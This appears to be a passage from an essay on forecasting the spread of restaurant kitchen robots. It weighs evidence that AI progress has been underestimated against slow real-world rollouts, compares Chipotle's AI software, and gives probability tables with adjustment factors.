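Forecasters who doubt the new robots should consider how much people have underestimated AI progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. The least accurate came from the general public and from superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting world events. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow. Todd expected faster progress than most, but he predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

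People make the same mistake in robotics. The designer of the humanoid test told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. A claim that a robot can't load a dishwasher will probably go out of date, possibly within a year.

But Todd's example is a test score, which rises the day a company releases a better model. Putting more robots in kitchens also requires signing contracts, sending technicians and training staff. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic in Todd's scoring, but they have been far too optimistic about kitchen robots, since none of the six announced plans succeeded.

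Todd's finding therefore applies to how soon a robot will be able to do a kitchen task, but not to how soon a thousand restaurants will have one. A forecaster can think AI will probably beat expectations again and still expect the next rollout to fall short of its plan.

### AI software in the same kitchens

Restaurants are already adopting AI without robots. In the third quarter of 2026, Chipotle began piloting a tool that forecasts demand and tells the crew how much food to cook and when. By late October it was in more than 500 restaurants, and Chipotle planned a national rollout for early 2027, according to Cansler. That is more than ten times the installed base of either Flippy or the Infinite Kitchen.

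The tool reached that point in four months at most. Chipotle's two-sided grill spread much faster at first than any robot, and it was in 74 restaurants in 2024 after a year of growth. The Infinite Kitchen reached 35 restaurants in three years.

Software like this needs no floor space, electrician or spare parts, and its mistakes do little harm. If the forecast is wrong, the cook makes too much rice, or notices the queue and ignores the screen. Drive-thru voice ordering was also software, but McDonald's ended its trial at about 100 restaurants, perhaps because the errors directly affected customers.

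These tools may also make robots harder to sell. Chipotle expects its forecasting tool to reduce waste, which is one of the savings that Miso claims for Flippy. Chipotle's AI recruiting assistant, Ava Cado, cut the time between an application and the first day of work from 12 days to four, which makes it easier to replace a cook who leaves. A robot will have to improve on the kitchen of 2028, which will already have this software and some of the easy savings.

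### How far to move the forecast

We can use the three-step formula to estimate the effect of better AI on the forecast. The table starts with the chances the record implied for each step and shows how the result changes under different assumptions about what better AI does.

| Assumption | Pilot | Rollout | Wide use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The record as it stands | 85% | 43% | 12.5% | 5% |
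| Machines do better in pilots | 95% | 60% | 12.5% | 7% |
| Pilots and rollouts are certain | 100% | 100% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Machines do better in pilots and are twice as likely to spread afterwards | 95% | 60% | 25% | 14% |

Better pilots alone can't lift the forecast above 12.5%. A higher forecast requires AI to help with the last step too. It probably does to some extent, because a machine with fewer faults needs fewer technicians and a machine that learns new tasks fits more menus. A reasonable estimate for a newly demonstrated kitchen robot with learned control is about 10% over five years, twice the old figure. This estimate shouldn't apply to a machine that is only advertised as using AI.

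Further evidence can then raise or lower the 10% estimate, which is odds of 1 to 9. The factors below are judgements, and each resulting probability assumes the forecaster has learned only that one piece of evidence.

| Evidence | Factor | New forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A higher score on a laboratory test | × 1 | 10% |
| Three months in an independent customer's restaurant, with under one intervention per 1,000 items | × 2 | 18% |
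| The same robot does the work of two stations, and the manager schedules one person fewer | × 2 | 18% |
| The full yearly cost is below $13,000 | × 4 | 31% |
| A customer with no stake in the maker uses it for a year, then orders at least 50 more | × 6 | 40% |
| A year passes after the first pilot with no new sites | × 0.5 | 5% |

A better test score gets a factor of 1, meaning it doesn't change the forecast, because the 10% already allows for robots continuing to improve quickly. If progress stopped, the forecast should go back towards 5%.

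Price gets a larger factor than reliability because the wok robots spread even though people still had to load them and plate the food. If a frying robot cost less than $13,000 a year, its maker would also no longer need to find unusually busy kitchens.

The factors overlap, so multiplying them together would be a mistake. Multiplying all the favourable ones gives a forecast of 91%, but a chain that orders 50 more robots does so largely because it has already seen that they are cheap and rarely stop. Once the chain places that order, the forecaster can mostly ignore the rows above it and start counting installations per month.
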